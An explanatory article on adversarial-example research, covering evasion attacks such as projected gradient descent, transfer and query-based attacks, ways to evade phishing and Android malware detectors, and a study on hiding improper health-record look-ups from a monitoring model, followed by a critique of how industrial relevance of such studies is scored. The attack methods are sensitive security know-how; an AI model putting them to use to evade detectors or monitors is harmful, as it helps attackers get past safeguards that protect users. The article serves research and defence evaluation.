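# Adversarial-example research and industrial deployment: how wide the gap is and how to judge a study's relevance

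## What is an adversarial example, and how does a laboratory study differ from a deployed system?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the usual illustration, someone changes each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that labeled the original correctly may then mislabel the altered version. Using such inputs against a model already in operation is called an evasion attack.

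Some of the earliest demonstrations, in 2004, targeted the simple linear classifiers inside spam filters, according to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Research expanded rapidly from 2013, when Christian Szegedy's and Battista Biggio's groups independently found efficient ways to compute adversarial examples, in Szegedy's case for neural networks that classify images. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on all kinds of attacks against machine learning published between 2021 and July 2024. Companies use machine learning in spam filters, malware scanners and many other products, but it is unclear how many of these papers are relevant to those products.

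### Threat models

An attack that is easy for one person can be impossible for another, so a study has to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) distinguish three goals. An attack on availability degrades a model until it is unusable. An attack on confidentiality copies the model or exposes its training data. An attack on integrity leaves the model working normally except on the inputs the attacker cares about. Evasion is an attack on integrity, and the attacker only has to alter the inputs to the finished model, not its training data.

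Attackers' knowledge of the model varies much more. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees at most the model's outputs. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) separates score-based attacks, which need the model's confidence in its answer, from decision-based attacks, which need only the answer. Both work by submitting many slightly different inputs, so they depend on the query budget, the number of inputs an attacker can submit before someone stops them or they run out of resources. A transfer attack can avoid these queries by computing the adversarial example on a substitute model and then trying it on the real target.

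Papers define "white-box" and "black-box" inconsistently, so a reader can't learn much from the term "black-box" in an abstract. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compares the definitions in papers from leading security conferences. In one paper the white-box attacker knows the training data, in another the white-box attacker doesn't, and in a third that second attacker is called "gray-box". In a fourth, a single sentence describes the black-box attacker as having no access to the target model and as having access to it through a programming interface.

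### One step of the gradient attack

The attack that most studies use as their yardstick is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It relies on the loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's output is when the right answer is known. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and raises the loss by adjusting the input. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, with the gradient taken at the current step, the update is

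$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

- $x$ is the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and $x^{t}$ is the altered image after $t$ steps.
- $y$ is the correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $L$ the loss.
- $\nabla_{x} L$ is the gradient: for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
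- $\operatorname{sgn}$ throws away the size of the gradient and keeps its direction, $+1$ or $-1$ (or $0$ where the gradient is exactly zero).
- $\alpha$ is the step size.
- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, here any change of at most $\varepsilon$ to each pixel.
- $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves a pixel that has left the permitted range back to the nearest edge of it.

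Suppose the limit $\varepsilon$ is 8/255 and the step $\alpha$ is 2/255, on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is full brightness. If a pixel's original value is 100/255, the attacker can set it anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. PGD normally starts from a random point in that range, such as 107/255. If the gradient at this pixel is $+0.003$, a brighter pixel would raise the loss. The sign is $+1$, so the step moves the pixel to 109/255, which is outside the range, and the projection brings it back to 108/255. A gradient of $-0.003$ would move the pixel to 105/255, which is within the range, so the projection would leave it there. A gradient of $+3$ would also lead to 108/255, because the step uses only the gradient's sign.

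All the other pixels move in the same step. This changes the image and therefore the gradient, so the attacker recomputes the gradient and repeats the process. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step the size of the whole limit.

Computing the gradient in the PGD formula exactly requires the model's parameters $\theta$, so plain PGD is a white-box attack. An attacker without the parameters has to estimate the gradient through queries or use the gradient of a substitute model.

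### The standard laboratory study

In a typical study, the researcher takes one image classifier and an academic dataset, which is a public collection that people use to compare methods rather than to run a product. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, is a common choice. The researcher limits how much each pixel can change, runs PGD on the test images, and reports accuracy under attack, which is the share of altered images that the model still labels correctly. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes this as the field's "standard" threat model and adds that its relevance to real deployments remains unclear. Even so, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), which covers much newer models that handle images and text, still introduces PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

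In one such study, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images that PGD had already altered, a defense called adversarial training. They then attacked the network with seven steps per attack, using the limit and step size from the worked example.

| Attack on the hardened network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box | 50.0% |
| Transfer from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
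| Transfer from a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

With 20 steps instead of seven, the white-box figure fell to 45.8%. These numbers date from 2017 and don't represent the current state of the art, but the differences between the rows are instructive. Every row uses the same model and permits the same change to each pixel. Whether an attack halves the test score or barely lowers it depends on what the attacker has to start with. Accuracy under attack is therefore a measure of both the model and the assumed attacker, and a figure quoted without specifying the attacker is close to meaningless.

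Researchers have a decent reason to prefer white-box testing, in which the attacker knows everything about the model. A defence that withstands such an attacker should also withstand one who knows less, and NIST gives this worst-case testing as the main purpose of white-box analysis. Researchers' preference for images and for testing models on their own is harder to justify as a representation of practice. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers from four top security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran their evaluations on image data, and only 20% experimented on real ML systems, meaning the model together with the filters, rules, monitoring and people around it in a product.

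### A phishing filter in operation

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a deployed commercial filter that looks for phishing pages, which imitate a company's real site to steal passwords. Several image classifiers examine a screenshot of each page. One identifies whose logo appears, another compares the page visually with known sites, and another checks for input forms. The system combines their results into a confidence score, which it uses to block or allow the page. If the score is uncertain, human analysts review the page, and the system trains on their verdicts. In July 2022, the filter processed hundreds of thousands of pages for the 40 most imitated sites and sent 9,174 of them to the analysts.

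The filter's data changes as companies redesign their logos and backgrounds, whereas CIFAR-10 is a fixed set of photographs. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the uncertain pages and set aside all but 100 because they looked unlike anything in the training data. Most of the filter's difficulty therefore came from unfamiliar pages, which a laboratory figure for accuracy under attack does not measure.

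A deployed system also has more components for an attacker to get past. Fooling the logo classifier doesn't help a phisher if the form detector still raises the score. In other products, an input may never reach a model. Network intrusion detectors commonly send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate path that uses no machine learning, and Facebook's spam filter puts several layers in front of the classifiers that researchers tend to attack.

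The phisher also has little access to the model and sees neither its parameters nor its confidence score. Even to learn whether the filter caught a page, they must subscribe to the company's product, load the page through it, and wait for the address to appear on a blocklist. This lack of access rules out plain PGD and makes a score-based attack hopeless. Attackers face similar limits in network intrusion detection, where, according to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), real attackers lack the deployed model's gradients and the systems aren't designed for outsiders to query. Not every product is this closed, though. OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, has public source code, and the white-box assumption can be realistic for software like that.

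A less obvious difference is what the attacker can change. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which holds real objects such as files, web pages and road signs, from the feature space, which holds the lists of numbers that a model receives. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its numbers, $x = \varphi(z)$. PGD produces a new $x$, but the attacker has to deliver a new $z$. This hardly matters for photographs, because a new list of pixel values is a new image. It matters a great deal for software, where the features might record which system functions a program calls, and following the gradient might mean deleting a call that the malware needs to work. In general, $\varphi$ has no inverse or derivative, so the attacker can neither compute a program from the desired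 numbers nor use the derivative of $\varphi$ to search for one.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four constraints on the altered object:

- The attacker must be able to make the change with the means at hand.
- The object must still do its job.
- It must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It must survive whatever processing comes before the model.

An earlier attack on Android malware detectors shows why the last of these matters. The attack added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares what the app may do. The malware still ran, but a routine check for unused permissions would have removed the added entries.

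Such attacks are still possible. The same researchers built one that respects all four constraints and tried it on a collection of 170,000 Android apps. It evaded a well-known malware classifier and its hardened version, and took a few minutes per app on average. The phisher's case probably lies between photographs and software. A phisher can put an altered logo on the page, but the numbers that reach the classifier depend on how the filter's software renders and scales it.

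Costs get little attention in the standard study, and 27% of the 88 papers don't mention them. Researchers who do measure an attacker's effort often count queries, which can mislead. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the records of a 2021 contest in which entrants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed entrant 608, so by that measure the winners' attack took much less effort. But the third-placed entrant was one person who finished on day 12, while the winners were two people who finished on day 42, though some of that time was spent waiting to see how rivals did. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, said in 2022 that computing the adversarial example is the cheap part for a criminal, and that the money goes into engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without a recognisable trace. Defenders have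 budgets too, and won't pay for protection that costs more than the losses it prevents.

Finally, the two settings differ in the people involved. A phishing page has to get past the filter, possibly past an analyst, and then deceive a customer. The customer never sees the genuine page alongside it, so the phisher doesn't need to keep each pixel within 8/255 of the original. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) counts among the main limits of traditional research the fact that real attackers don't have to keep their changes imperceptible. In this respect, the laboratory set-up makes the attacker too weak. A classifier could score very well under PGD and still fail on a blurred logo, because blurring changes many pixels by far more than the limit.

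### A good study and a useful one

A company can therefore learn almost nothing about its own product from a well-conducted study. Researchers have ways of scoring studies on two separate qualities, rigor and industrial relevance. Rigor is how well a study reports its context, its design and the threats to its validity. Industrial relevance is how closely its subjects, context, scale and research method match real use. The experiment by Mądry and colleagues is careful and has been very useful to other researchers, but the operator of the phishing filter could not learn from it whether the filter is in danger. Apruzzese and colleagues say explicitly that each paper they reviewed is correct, and they criticize what the papers as a whole leave out.

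A realistic setting doesn't guarantee that a study is relevant to deployed systems either. Eykholt and colleagues examine *How to Cover up Anomalous Accesses to Electronic Health Records*, a paper from a leading conference, USENIX Security 2023, in which a doctor or nurse hides improper look-ups of patient records from a model that monitors the hospital's access logs. The paper assumes that the attacker has white-box access to the detector and all or part of the access log. Attempts to find innocent-looking requests as cover succeeded every time with the full log and 25% of the time with the partial log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even the partial log means knowing about 24,700 requests in a week, while a physician working all seven days would see roughly 140 patients. Technical staff might plausibly have that knowledge, but Eykholt and colleagues observe that if they are in on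 the scheme, the hospital has an insider problem, and the insiders could bypass the detector entirely.

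## How is the industrial relevance of a study scored?

The usual method for scoring relevance comes from software engineering. Martin Ivarsson and Tony Gorschek published it in *A method for evaluating rigor and industrial relevance of technology evaluations* (2011). A "technology" here is almost anything a software company could adopt to work better, such as a way of interviewing customers or a tool for checking specifications. A technology evaluation is a study that tries one out.

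The classification also appears in Ivarsson's doctoral thesis, *Experience driven software process assessment and improvement*, which is about how companies can improve their software development. A company considering a new technique needs to know how good the evidence for it is. Ivarsson and Gorschek wanted that evidence to come from step-wise validation, in which researchers try a technique first in the laboratory, where a failure does little harm, then in more realistic settings, and finally with real users working on real applications. A manager who reads the resulting papers wants a test that resembles the company's own situation, and enough detail about the test to judge whether to believe the result. The method scores these separately, the first as relevance and the second as rigor.

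On this view, a low relevance score does not count against an early study. A field has a problem when it keeps producing early studies and hardly any late ones. Ivarsson and Gorschek found something close to this in requirements engineering, which means finding out and writing down what software has to do. For *Technology transfer decision support in requirements engineering research* (2009), they reviewed every paper in the journal *Requirements Engineering* that evaluated a technology. Very few had a realistic scale, application or subjects, and the choice of subjects left the most room for improvement. In their 2011 paper, they applied the scoring method to software engineering journals in general and found that most evaluations of requirements-engineering techniques lacked both rigor and relevance, and that relevance had not improved over time. The lack of improvement is arguably the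 worse result, because techniques that were moving through the steps should have produced more realistic studies over the years.

*On the Pragmatic Design of Literature Studies in Software Engineering* (2016), a guideline for people who review research, suggests using the method to help select papers. A 2024 review applied it to adversarial machine learning.

### The seven marks

A reviewer gives each study seven marks, using two rubrics (tables that tell a marker what earns each mark). Barros-Justo, Sepúlveda and colleagues (2017), in *The use of controlled vocabularies in requirements engineering activities*, print both rubrics, adapted to their own subject, which is agreed lists of terms for writing requirements. In more general wording, the rubric for rigor is:

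| Rigor | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The paper describes the setting well enough for a reader to compare it with another | The paper mentions the setting, but a reader can't compare it with another | No description |
| Study design | A reader can understand what the researchers measured, how they selected cases and what control they used | The paper describes the design but leaves out something a reader needs | No description |
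| Validity | The paper discusses several kinds of threat to validity and the measures against them | The paper mentions threats without detail | No mention |

A threat to validity is a reason why the result might be wrong or might not hold elsewhere. The rubric for relevance has no half marks:

| Relevance | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | The people in the study are representative of the intended users | They are not |
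| Context | The setting represents the intended use, which here means industry | It does not |
| Scale | The applications are of realistic size | They are toy examples |
| Research method | The method helps in investigating real situations and is relevant to practitioners | It does not |

The reviewer adds up each table, so rigor runs from 0 to 3 and relevance from 0 to 4.

"Context" appears in both tables, but the rigor mark for it depends on how well the paper describes the setting, while the relevance mark depends on how realistic the setting is. A study of an attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier that fully documents the network, data and attack gets 1 for context under rigor and 0 under relevance. A report that a defense "worked well in production at a large bank", with no details about the bank or its systems, gets the opposite scores or close to them.

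The rigor marks also depend more on how well a study is reported than on how well it was done. Researchers who choose a poor control group but describe it clearly can still get the full mark for study design, so a rigor score of 3 doesn't mean that a study's conclusion is right. This is less of a flaw than it sounds, because a clear description at least lets the reader find the mistake.

*Management of quality requirements in agile and rapid software development* (Behutiye, Karhapää and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how a study's subjects are scored. If researchers propose a technique for software developers, their study gets a 1 if they try it out with practicing developers and a 0 if they use students.

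The "subjects" criterion is easy to apply to a technique that people use, but harder to apply to attack studies, because many of them involve no people. A reviewer could take "subjects" to mean the attacker, the engineers who would have to run a defense, or the model under attack, and could score the same paper differently under each reading. The software engineering rubric doesn't resolve this, so anyone who applies it to adversarial examples has to choose a meaning and state it.

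### Four groups and the studies on the border

Munir, Moayyed and Petersen (2014), in *Considering rigor and relevance when evaluating test driven development*, sorted studies into four groups by whether they scored high or low on rigor and on relevance. The studies examined test-driven development, in which programmers write tests before the code that has to pass them. Earlier reviews had reached different conclusions about the practice, and the results also differed between the four groups. The studies with high rigor and high relevance showed a clear improvement in external quality (roughly, how well the finished software does what its users need), apparently with some loss of productivity. Many studies in the other groups showed no difference, which made the overall results less favorable.

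This is the best argument for scoring studies, since it shows that the scores can change what a reader concludes from a literature. But the studies in the best group looked at only a few outcomes, and Munir and colleagues asked for industry experiments and long-running case studies to confirm the result. Ten years later, *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) still describes attempts to explain the conflicting results by context, or by rigor and relevance, as not fully satisfactory. It suggests that measurement may be to blame, because experimenters use different sets of acceptance tests to measure quality. Neither rubric scores the quality of the measuring instrument. This omission matters for attack studies, because the measured safety of a network depends on the attack used to test it. The network that Mądry and colleagues hardened, for example, looked safer under seven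 attack steps than under 20.

Ouriques, Wnuk and colleagues (2018), in *Knowledge Management Strategies and Processes in Agile Software Development*, borrowed the four groups for a review of 32 studies of how software companies share knowledge. Gorschek was one of the reviewers. They print these limits:

| Group | Rigor | Relevance | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Above 1.5 | Above 2 | 12 |
| B1 | 1.5 or less | 2 or more | 16 |
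| B2 | Above 1.5 | 2 or less | 1 |
| C | 1.5 or less | 2 or less | 3 |

In the grouping by Ouriques and colleagues, a study with low rigor and a relevance of exactly 2 belongs to both B1 and C. This is presumably a slip, since group A requires a relevance of more than 2. Behutiye and colleagues scored 106 empirical studies and placed the 61 with a rigor of at least 1.5 and a relevance of at least 2 in the top corner of their chart. A study that scores exactly 1.5 for rigor and 2 for relevance is therefore among the best for Behutiye and colleagues, but in the bottom group for Ouriques and colleagues once the slip is corrected.

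Such a study is not unusual, because both limits are the midpoints of their scales, and more combinations of marks add up to the midpoint than to any other total. Of the 27 possible combinations for rigor, seven add up to 1.5. Of the 16 for relevance, six add up to 2. Real marks don't spread evenly over the combinations, but a reader who sees "high relevance" in a review should still check where the reviewers set the limit.

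Relevance scores also depend on which studies the reviewers included. Ouriques and colleagues rated 28 of their 32 studies as highly relevant, and Behutiye and colleagues gave 80 of their 106 studies a score of 2 or more. Reviews that select for empirical work in companies will find a lot of relevance. Ouriques and colleagues were looking for empirical studies of companies at work, and more than half of the studies in Behutiye and colleagues' review were case studies. Although these results are much better than those from 2011, they therefore can't show that software engineering research as a whole has improved.

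### Can an experiment get full marks?

The fourth relevance mark depends on the research method, and this criterion fits attack studies badly. Barros-Justo and colleagues give the mark to case studies, descriptive surveys and action research (in which researchers help an organization change something and study what happens). They give conceptual analysis a 0 and don't list laboratory experiments. Behutiye and colleagues give 0 to laboratory experiments and experiments on software, but allow a 1 for "controlled experiments". Most laboratory experiments are controlled, so a reviewer could defend either mark.

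Nearly every attack study is an experiment on software, in which the researcher submits altered inputs and counts how many get through. If an experiment scores 0 for research method, the study can score at most 3 out of 4, even if the researcher attacks a live product at full scale. A 3 still counts as high relevance in both reviews. Where high relevance means more than 2, an experiment needs all three of the other marks, while a case study needs only two of them.

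An old argument for treating experiments this way comes from the software researcher Robert Glass, quoted in Tax (2014), *Analyzing a practitioner's perspective on relevance of published empirical research*. Glass held that research on information systems can't be both rigorous and relevant, because a rigorous experiment needs a controlled environment of limited scope and the real world is hardly ever like that. The scores don't settle whether he was right. In the review by Behutiye and colleagues, 16 of the 106 studies got full marks for both rigor and relevance, which seems to contradict him, but Glass meant experimental control, while the rubric's rigor score is mostly about reporting. Realism has a drawback too. Lecture slides on research methods from SIESTA (2025) describe field studies as maximally realistic but not generalizable.

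An experiment with developers can mislead because a developer may work differently during a two-hour exercise than on a year-long project. This objection is only partly convincing for attack studies. A fixed model computes its output in the same way whoever submits the input, so if an attack gets past the product in an experiment, the product has that weakness. But an experiment is a poor guide to how people behave around the model, such as whether an analyst would notice the attack in a normal week or whether a criminal would bother with it. Incident records and interviews are better for that. A sensible reviewer might therefore give the method mark to an experiment on a running product and withhold it from one on a laboratory copy, as long as the reviewer states that rule.

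### What the total leaves out

Yes-or-no marks are crude, most of all for scale. For a phishing filter that processes hundreds of thousands of pages a month, a test on ten pages is clearly too small. A test on 5,000 pages could be adequate for some questions and far too small for others, such as estimating how many false alarms analysts would have to deal with. The reviewer still has to choose between 0 and 1. Half marks, which the rigor rubric has, would make the scoring less crude but wouldn't show which questions the study is large enough to answer.

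Adding the marks with equal weights can also give the same total to studies that are useful to different readers. One study scores 2 for relevance because practicing engineers took part in a case study, although it used a toy application in a classroom. Another scores 2 for a laboratory-style experiment on a company's own system at full scale, with no practitioners involved. An operator who wants to know whether an attack would succeed will learn much more from the experiment, while a training department might prefer the case study. No fixed weights would suit both, so it is better to publish the separate marks next to the total.

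The four marks also tend to go together. A case study inside a company gets the mark for method, almost certainly gets the one for context, and often gets the other two because the company's own staff and projects are available. A laboratory experiment can miss all four. Much of a study's total may therefore reflect whether the researchers had access to a company, rather than four independent facts.

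### Would two reviewers give the same marks?

Words like "representative" and "realistic" leave room for judgment, so agreement between reviewers is an obvious thing to check. The percentage of identical marks is a poor measure of it, because two people who marked at random would sometimes agree too. Statisticians therefore use kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

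Behutiye and colleagues tried out their data form, together with the quality marks, on five papers and agreed on more than 75% of the entries. How good that is depends on how evenly the marks are split. Suppose two reviewers agree on exactly 75% of the marks for one yes-or-no criterion. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.5 if each reviewer gives a 1 to half the papers, because chance alone would produce 50% agreement. It falls to about 0.02 if each gives a 1 to 85% of the papers, because chance would then produce 74.5%. Lopsided marks are common in reviews where most studies come from companies, so a raw percentage is weak evidence of reliable scoring.

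Ouriques and colleagues had two people score every paper separately, discuss the differences and settle on a final score. This is good practice, though the final score doesn't show how far apart the two were at the start. In one round of selecting papers, the two reviewers reached a kappa of only 0.18, because several papers didn't make clear whether the company studied was using agile methods. After they removed the unclear papers and tried again, kappa rose to 0.89. Some disagreement therefore comes from vague papers, and rewording a rubric won't fix it.

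Tax tested agreement directly using a different instrument, a 20-question checklist for practitioners judging whether a paper was relevant to them. Kitchenham and colleagues devised the checklist, and Daneva and colleagues revised it. Five master's students, including Tax, applied it to 24 papers. Of the 19 questions analyzed, 15 had a negative kappa. Only two showed agreement significantly better than chance, and their kappas were just 0.19 and 0.15.

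One of the questions that failed, whether a paper shows that its results scale to real life, is close to the scale mark in the relevance rubric. Three of the students checked whether the paper gave a reason to think its results would scale, one judged whether that reason was sound, and one decided independently whether the study would scale. All three readings are reasonable. The two questions that did better were whether a paper claims relevance to industry and whether it states implications for practice. A rater can answer both by finding a sentence in the text. If this carries over to Ivarsson and Gorschek's method, reviewers should agree more easily on whether a paper describes its setting than on whether the setting is realistic, which would make relevance the less reliable of the two scores.

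That level of agreement may not carry over. The checklist was longer, some of its questions were badly worded, and two students misread one of them as an open question, which lowered the agreement for reasons unrelated to relevance. The checklist was also meant for consultants but tested on students, so Tax's study would itself get a 0 for subjects. Still, a reviewer who scores attack studies would do well to write down in advance what counts as realistic, and to report how often a second reviewer agreed before the two discussed their scores.

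### Realism and usefulness

Even if reviewers agreed perfectly, the relevance score would be a reliable measure only of how realistic a study is, not how useful it is. No mark depends on whether the problem matters, so a careful case study that tests a technique on a company's largest project, with its own staff, could get 4 out of 4 even if nobody in the company needs the technique.

The plan for a survey of practitioners, *How do Practitioners Perceive the Relevance of Requirements Engineering Research?* (2017), takes the stricter view that practical relevance can be judged only afterwards, by whether people adopt the ideas. This is a good definition, but adoption comes too late to guide anyone who has to decide now, and it also depends on price and fashion. The survey's organizers settled for asking practitioners what they thought of published papers. The later study of the same name (2020)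 compared the ratings by publication venue, ties to industry, research method and topic. The relevance rubric includes method, and its context mark is at least close to ties to industry, but it leaves out topic.

Tax found no significant association between the papers' checklist scores and how often other researchers had cited them (rank correlation −0.10, p = 0.53). This is weak evidence either way on whether citations indicate a paper's industrial relevance, because Tax had already concluded that the checklist was probably unfit for measuring relevance.

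For adversarial examples, the relevance rubric's most serious gap is that it doesn't specifically cover what the attacker knows, can change or has the resources to do. A study can use a realistic system and real data and still assume an attacker who doesn't exist. For example, the attack on hospital access logs that Eykholt and colleagues criticized needed far more knowledge of the logs than a doctor would have. A strict reviewer might consider the attacker when scoring context, but another could leave it out without breaking any rule. A laboratory study that scores 0 can also be useful, because it may be the first to show that a kind of attack is possible, and engineers who read it will know what to look for.

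Researchers who have used the method don't regard the question as settled. Kai Petersen worked on the 2014 review of test-driven development, and ten years later Petersen, Börstler and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Revisiting the construct and assessment of industrial relevance in software engineering research* that it is unclear how to achieve industrial relevance and how researchers communicate and assess it. They propose a reasoning framework for designing, reporting and judging studies. *Towards Lean Research Inception* (2025) builds on that framework and moves the assessment to the start of a project, when researchers and practitioners can examine the research problem together. For attack research, this would mean asking the operator of a phishing filter whether a particular evasion would matter before working on it for a year. That would help researchers choose relevant topics much more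 than a score given after publication, but it wouldn't help a reader assess the thousands of papers already finished.

### The case for a simple rubric

Longer checklists have problems of their own. *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020), a literature review, scores each of ten questions 0, 0.5 or 1 and sorts the totals into low (up to 3.5), medium (4 to 6.5) and high (7 or more). The questions cover rigor, credibility and relevance, but they feed into one total, so good reporting can make up for a lack of realism. Two separate scores prevent this. Tax's 20-question test required information that the papers didn't contain. None of them discussed the risks of adopting a technique or the difficulties of transferring it to a company, so the questions on those topics couldn't distinguish one paper from another.

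With only seven marks, a reviewer can score a hundred papers and a reader can check the scores. A reader who thinks the reviewer was too generous about scale can change that one mark and see whether the conclusion still holds. A general verdict that a paper is "practical" is much harder to dispute. Because the marks are coarse, they are most reliable when the differences between studies are large, such as between a test on a small public dataset and a trial inside a company.

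How much the rubric's faults matter depends on how people use it. Barros-Justo and colleagues suggest using it to exclude weak studies from a review, and using the rigor score to judge how strong the evidence for a finding is. Excluding studies by their relevance total is risky for attack research, because a fixed cutoff could exclude a sound experiment over a disputed method mark, or keep an otherwise realistic study that assumes an impossible attacker. Using the scores to describe a whole literature is much safer. If nearly every paper gets a 0 for context, a few doubtful marks won't change the overall result, and the next question is why researchers keep choosing that setting.

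## Why are most studies run on academic datasets?

Even studies of adversarial machine learning that are set in industry tend to be careful work done under conditions unlike those in industry. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industry*, Jedrzejewski, Thode and colleagues (2024) reviewed such studies and scored each one for rigor and relevance, using a method that Gorschek, one of the reviewers, had helped devise. This summary relies on the review's abstract, which reports that every study had high rigor and low relevance. The reviewers concluded that the studies were thoroughly designed and documented but offered little that practitioners could relate to.

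That result is poor compared with those in the reviews of company studies in software engineering. The rubric's doubtful treatment of experiments can't explain it by itself, because it lowers a study's score by at most one of the usual four marks.

Apruzzese and colleagues provide the most detailed count of what researchers test. They picked 131 candidates from the 1,549 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and kept the 88 about attacks on machine learning or defenses against them. Two of them independently read each paper and answered the same 12 questions about it, then compared their answers.

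| What the 88 papers did | Papers |
|---|---|
| Considered only deep learning (neural networks) | 78 |
| Experimented on "benchmarks" | 80% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection | 5% |
| Released their source code | 51% |
| Gave a cost in money | 3 |

The 5% is the most surprising figure, because one would expect malware and phishing to be common subjects at security conferences. "Benchmarks" probably means anything other than a real ML system, because the other 20% of papers experimented on real ones. The three papers that reported a cost in money counted only expenses, and Apruzzese and colleagues found no paper that measured human effort.

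A count by dataset is available for a much smaller sample. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference: six on CIFAR-10, two on ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs) and one on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits). All three are academic datasets.

### A shared yardstick

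The best reason for using CIFAR-10 is that other researchers use it. A researcher who proposes a new defense has to show that it beats older ones, and the comparison is fair only if all of them are tested on the same images, with the same limit on how much an attack can change each image. Under the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, a defense tested on MNIST kept 55% accuracy and one tested on CIFAR-10 kept 47%. The first defense is not necessarily better, because MNIST's handwritten digits are much easier to classify than CIFAR-10's photographs.

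Public data also lets other researchers check a result. Athalye and colleagues could download the same images, rebuild the defenses and attack them, even though only four of the nine defenses came with complete source code. They couldn't have done this if nine companies had each tested a defense on their own customers' data.

The drawback of a shared benchmark is that it narrows what researchers measure to accuracy under attack. A researcher who instead tracks a phishing filter for a month gets no number to compare with other researchers' results, even if the filter's operator might learn a lot from the study.

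### Systems that researchers can't see

Many researchers who would prefer to test a real product can't get access to one. Most products are closed, so customers can use them but can't inspect the code or components. Others are what Apruzzese and colleagues call invisible, meaning that the people whose behavior they judge may not know the system has acted, let alone when or why. A researcher can safely assume that a social network uses machine learning against spam, but can't build a realistic copy of the system without knowing how its parts fit together.

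Researchers can attack a closed product from the outside, but the result is harder to explain. Apruzzese and colleagues mention an attack on Google Translate in which changing certain characters produced a wrong translation. Outsiders could not tell whether the fault was in the translation model or in the software that prepares the text for it. An operator would still want to know about the failure, but a scientist studying why models fail would learn more from an open network trained on CIFAR-10.

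Researchers could ask companies for help, but Apruzzese and colleagues describe contacting practitioners as daunting. Their group included employees of Meta and Norton, which probably helped with their case studies of Facebook's spam filter and a commercial phishing filter.

Lack of access may also explain some of researchers' preference for deep learning. Companies have stored data in database tables for decades, and they don't necessarily analyze it with neural networks. A researcher who doesn't know which models a company uses will tend to pick the kind other researchers study. But lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because some real systems, such as OpenPilot, are open to anyone.

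### Data that companies can't share

Even a company that wants to cooperate can't share everything. It has to protect the privacy of the customers and employees its data comes from, and it may keep its code secret so that attackers don't get a complete view of the system. As a compromise, Apruzzese and colleagues published the 100 pages they had analyzed in depth for their study of the phishing filter, but did not name the company.

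Confidentiality makes it harder for a study to score well on both relevance and rigor. A study on private data is likely to gain marks for relevance, but other researchers can't repeat it. If the company also restricts what the paper may describe, or the conference's page limit leaves no room for the details, the study loses marks for rigor. Of these problems, a study on CIFAR-10 faces only the page limit. A researcher who wants to be rigorous therefore has a reason to choose the less relevant setting, which fits the pattern that Jedrzejewski and colleagues found.

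Company secrecy does not explain all the missing code, though. About half of the 88 papers came without code, and only 20% involved real systems, so at least 29% of the papers reported experiments on benchmarks without releasing the code. Apruzzese and colleagues suspect that fear of criticism is part of the reason. They give the example of DeepSec, a platform for testing attacks and defenses. Its creators released their code, which allowed other researchers to find some of the flaws in its published evaluation.

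### The work of imitating a product

A researcher without access to a product could build an imitation of it. For a phishing filter, this would mean writing software that renders each page, training several classifiers, combining their results, and finding some stand-in for the human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues list the difficulty of building such a pipeline, along with the shortage of open systems, as a reason for the current state of the research. They also think that custom-made systems hardly reflect realistic use. Months of extra work may therefore not make a study much more relevant, and a reviewer can still object that no company's filter works that way.

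Even critics of the standard study use academic datasets, the easier option. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers should stop treating the model in isolation, and they propose monitoring the queries that users send. They tested this on CIFAR-10, using PGD with the same limit and step size as Mądry and colleagues. To see whether monitoring would cause false alarms in a service with many users, they ran one detector on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 117,577 photographs of landmarks and 4,890 voice commands, and it raised none.

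This is encouraging, since some photographs of the same landmark must look quite similar. But the detector looks for nearly identical queries, so it could also flag a customer who uploads the same photo five times because the page is slow to load. A test collection doesn't include that behavior, and researchers would need a real service's logs to measure how often it happens.

### Seven defenses that failed

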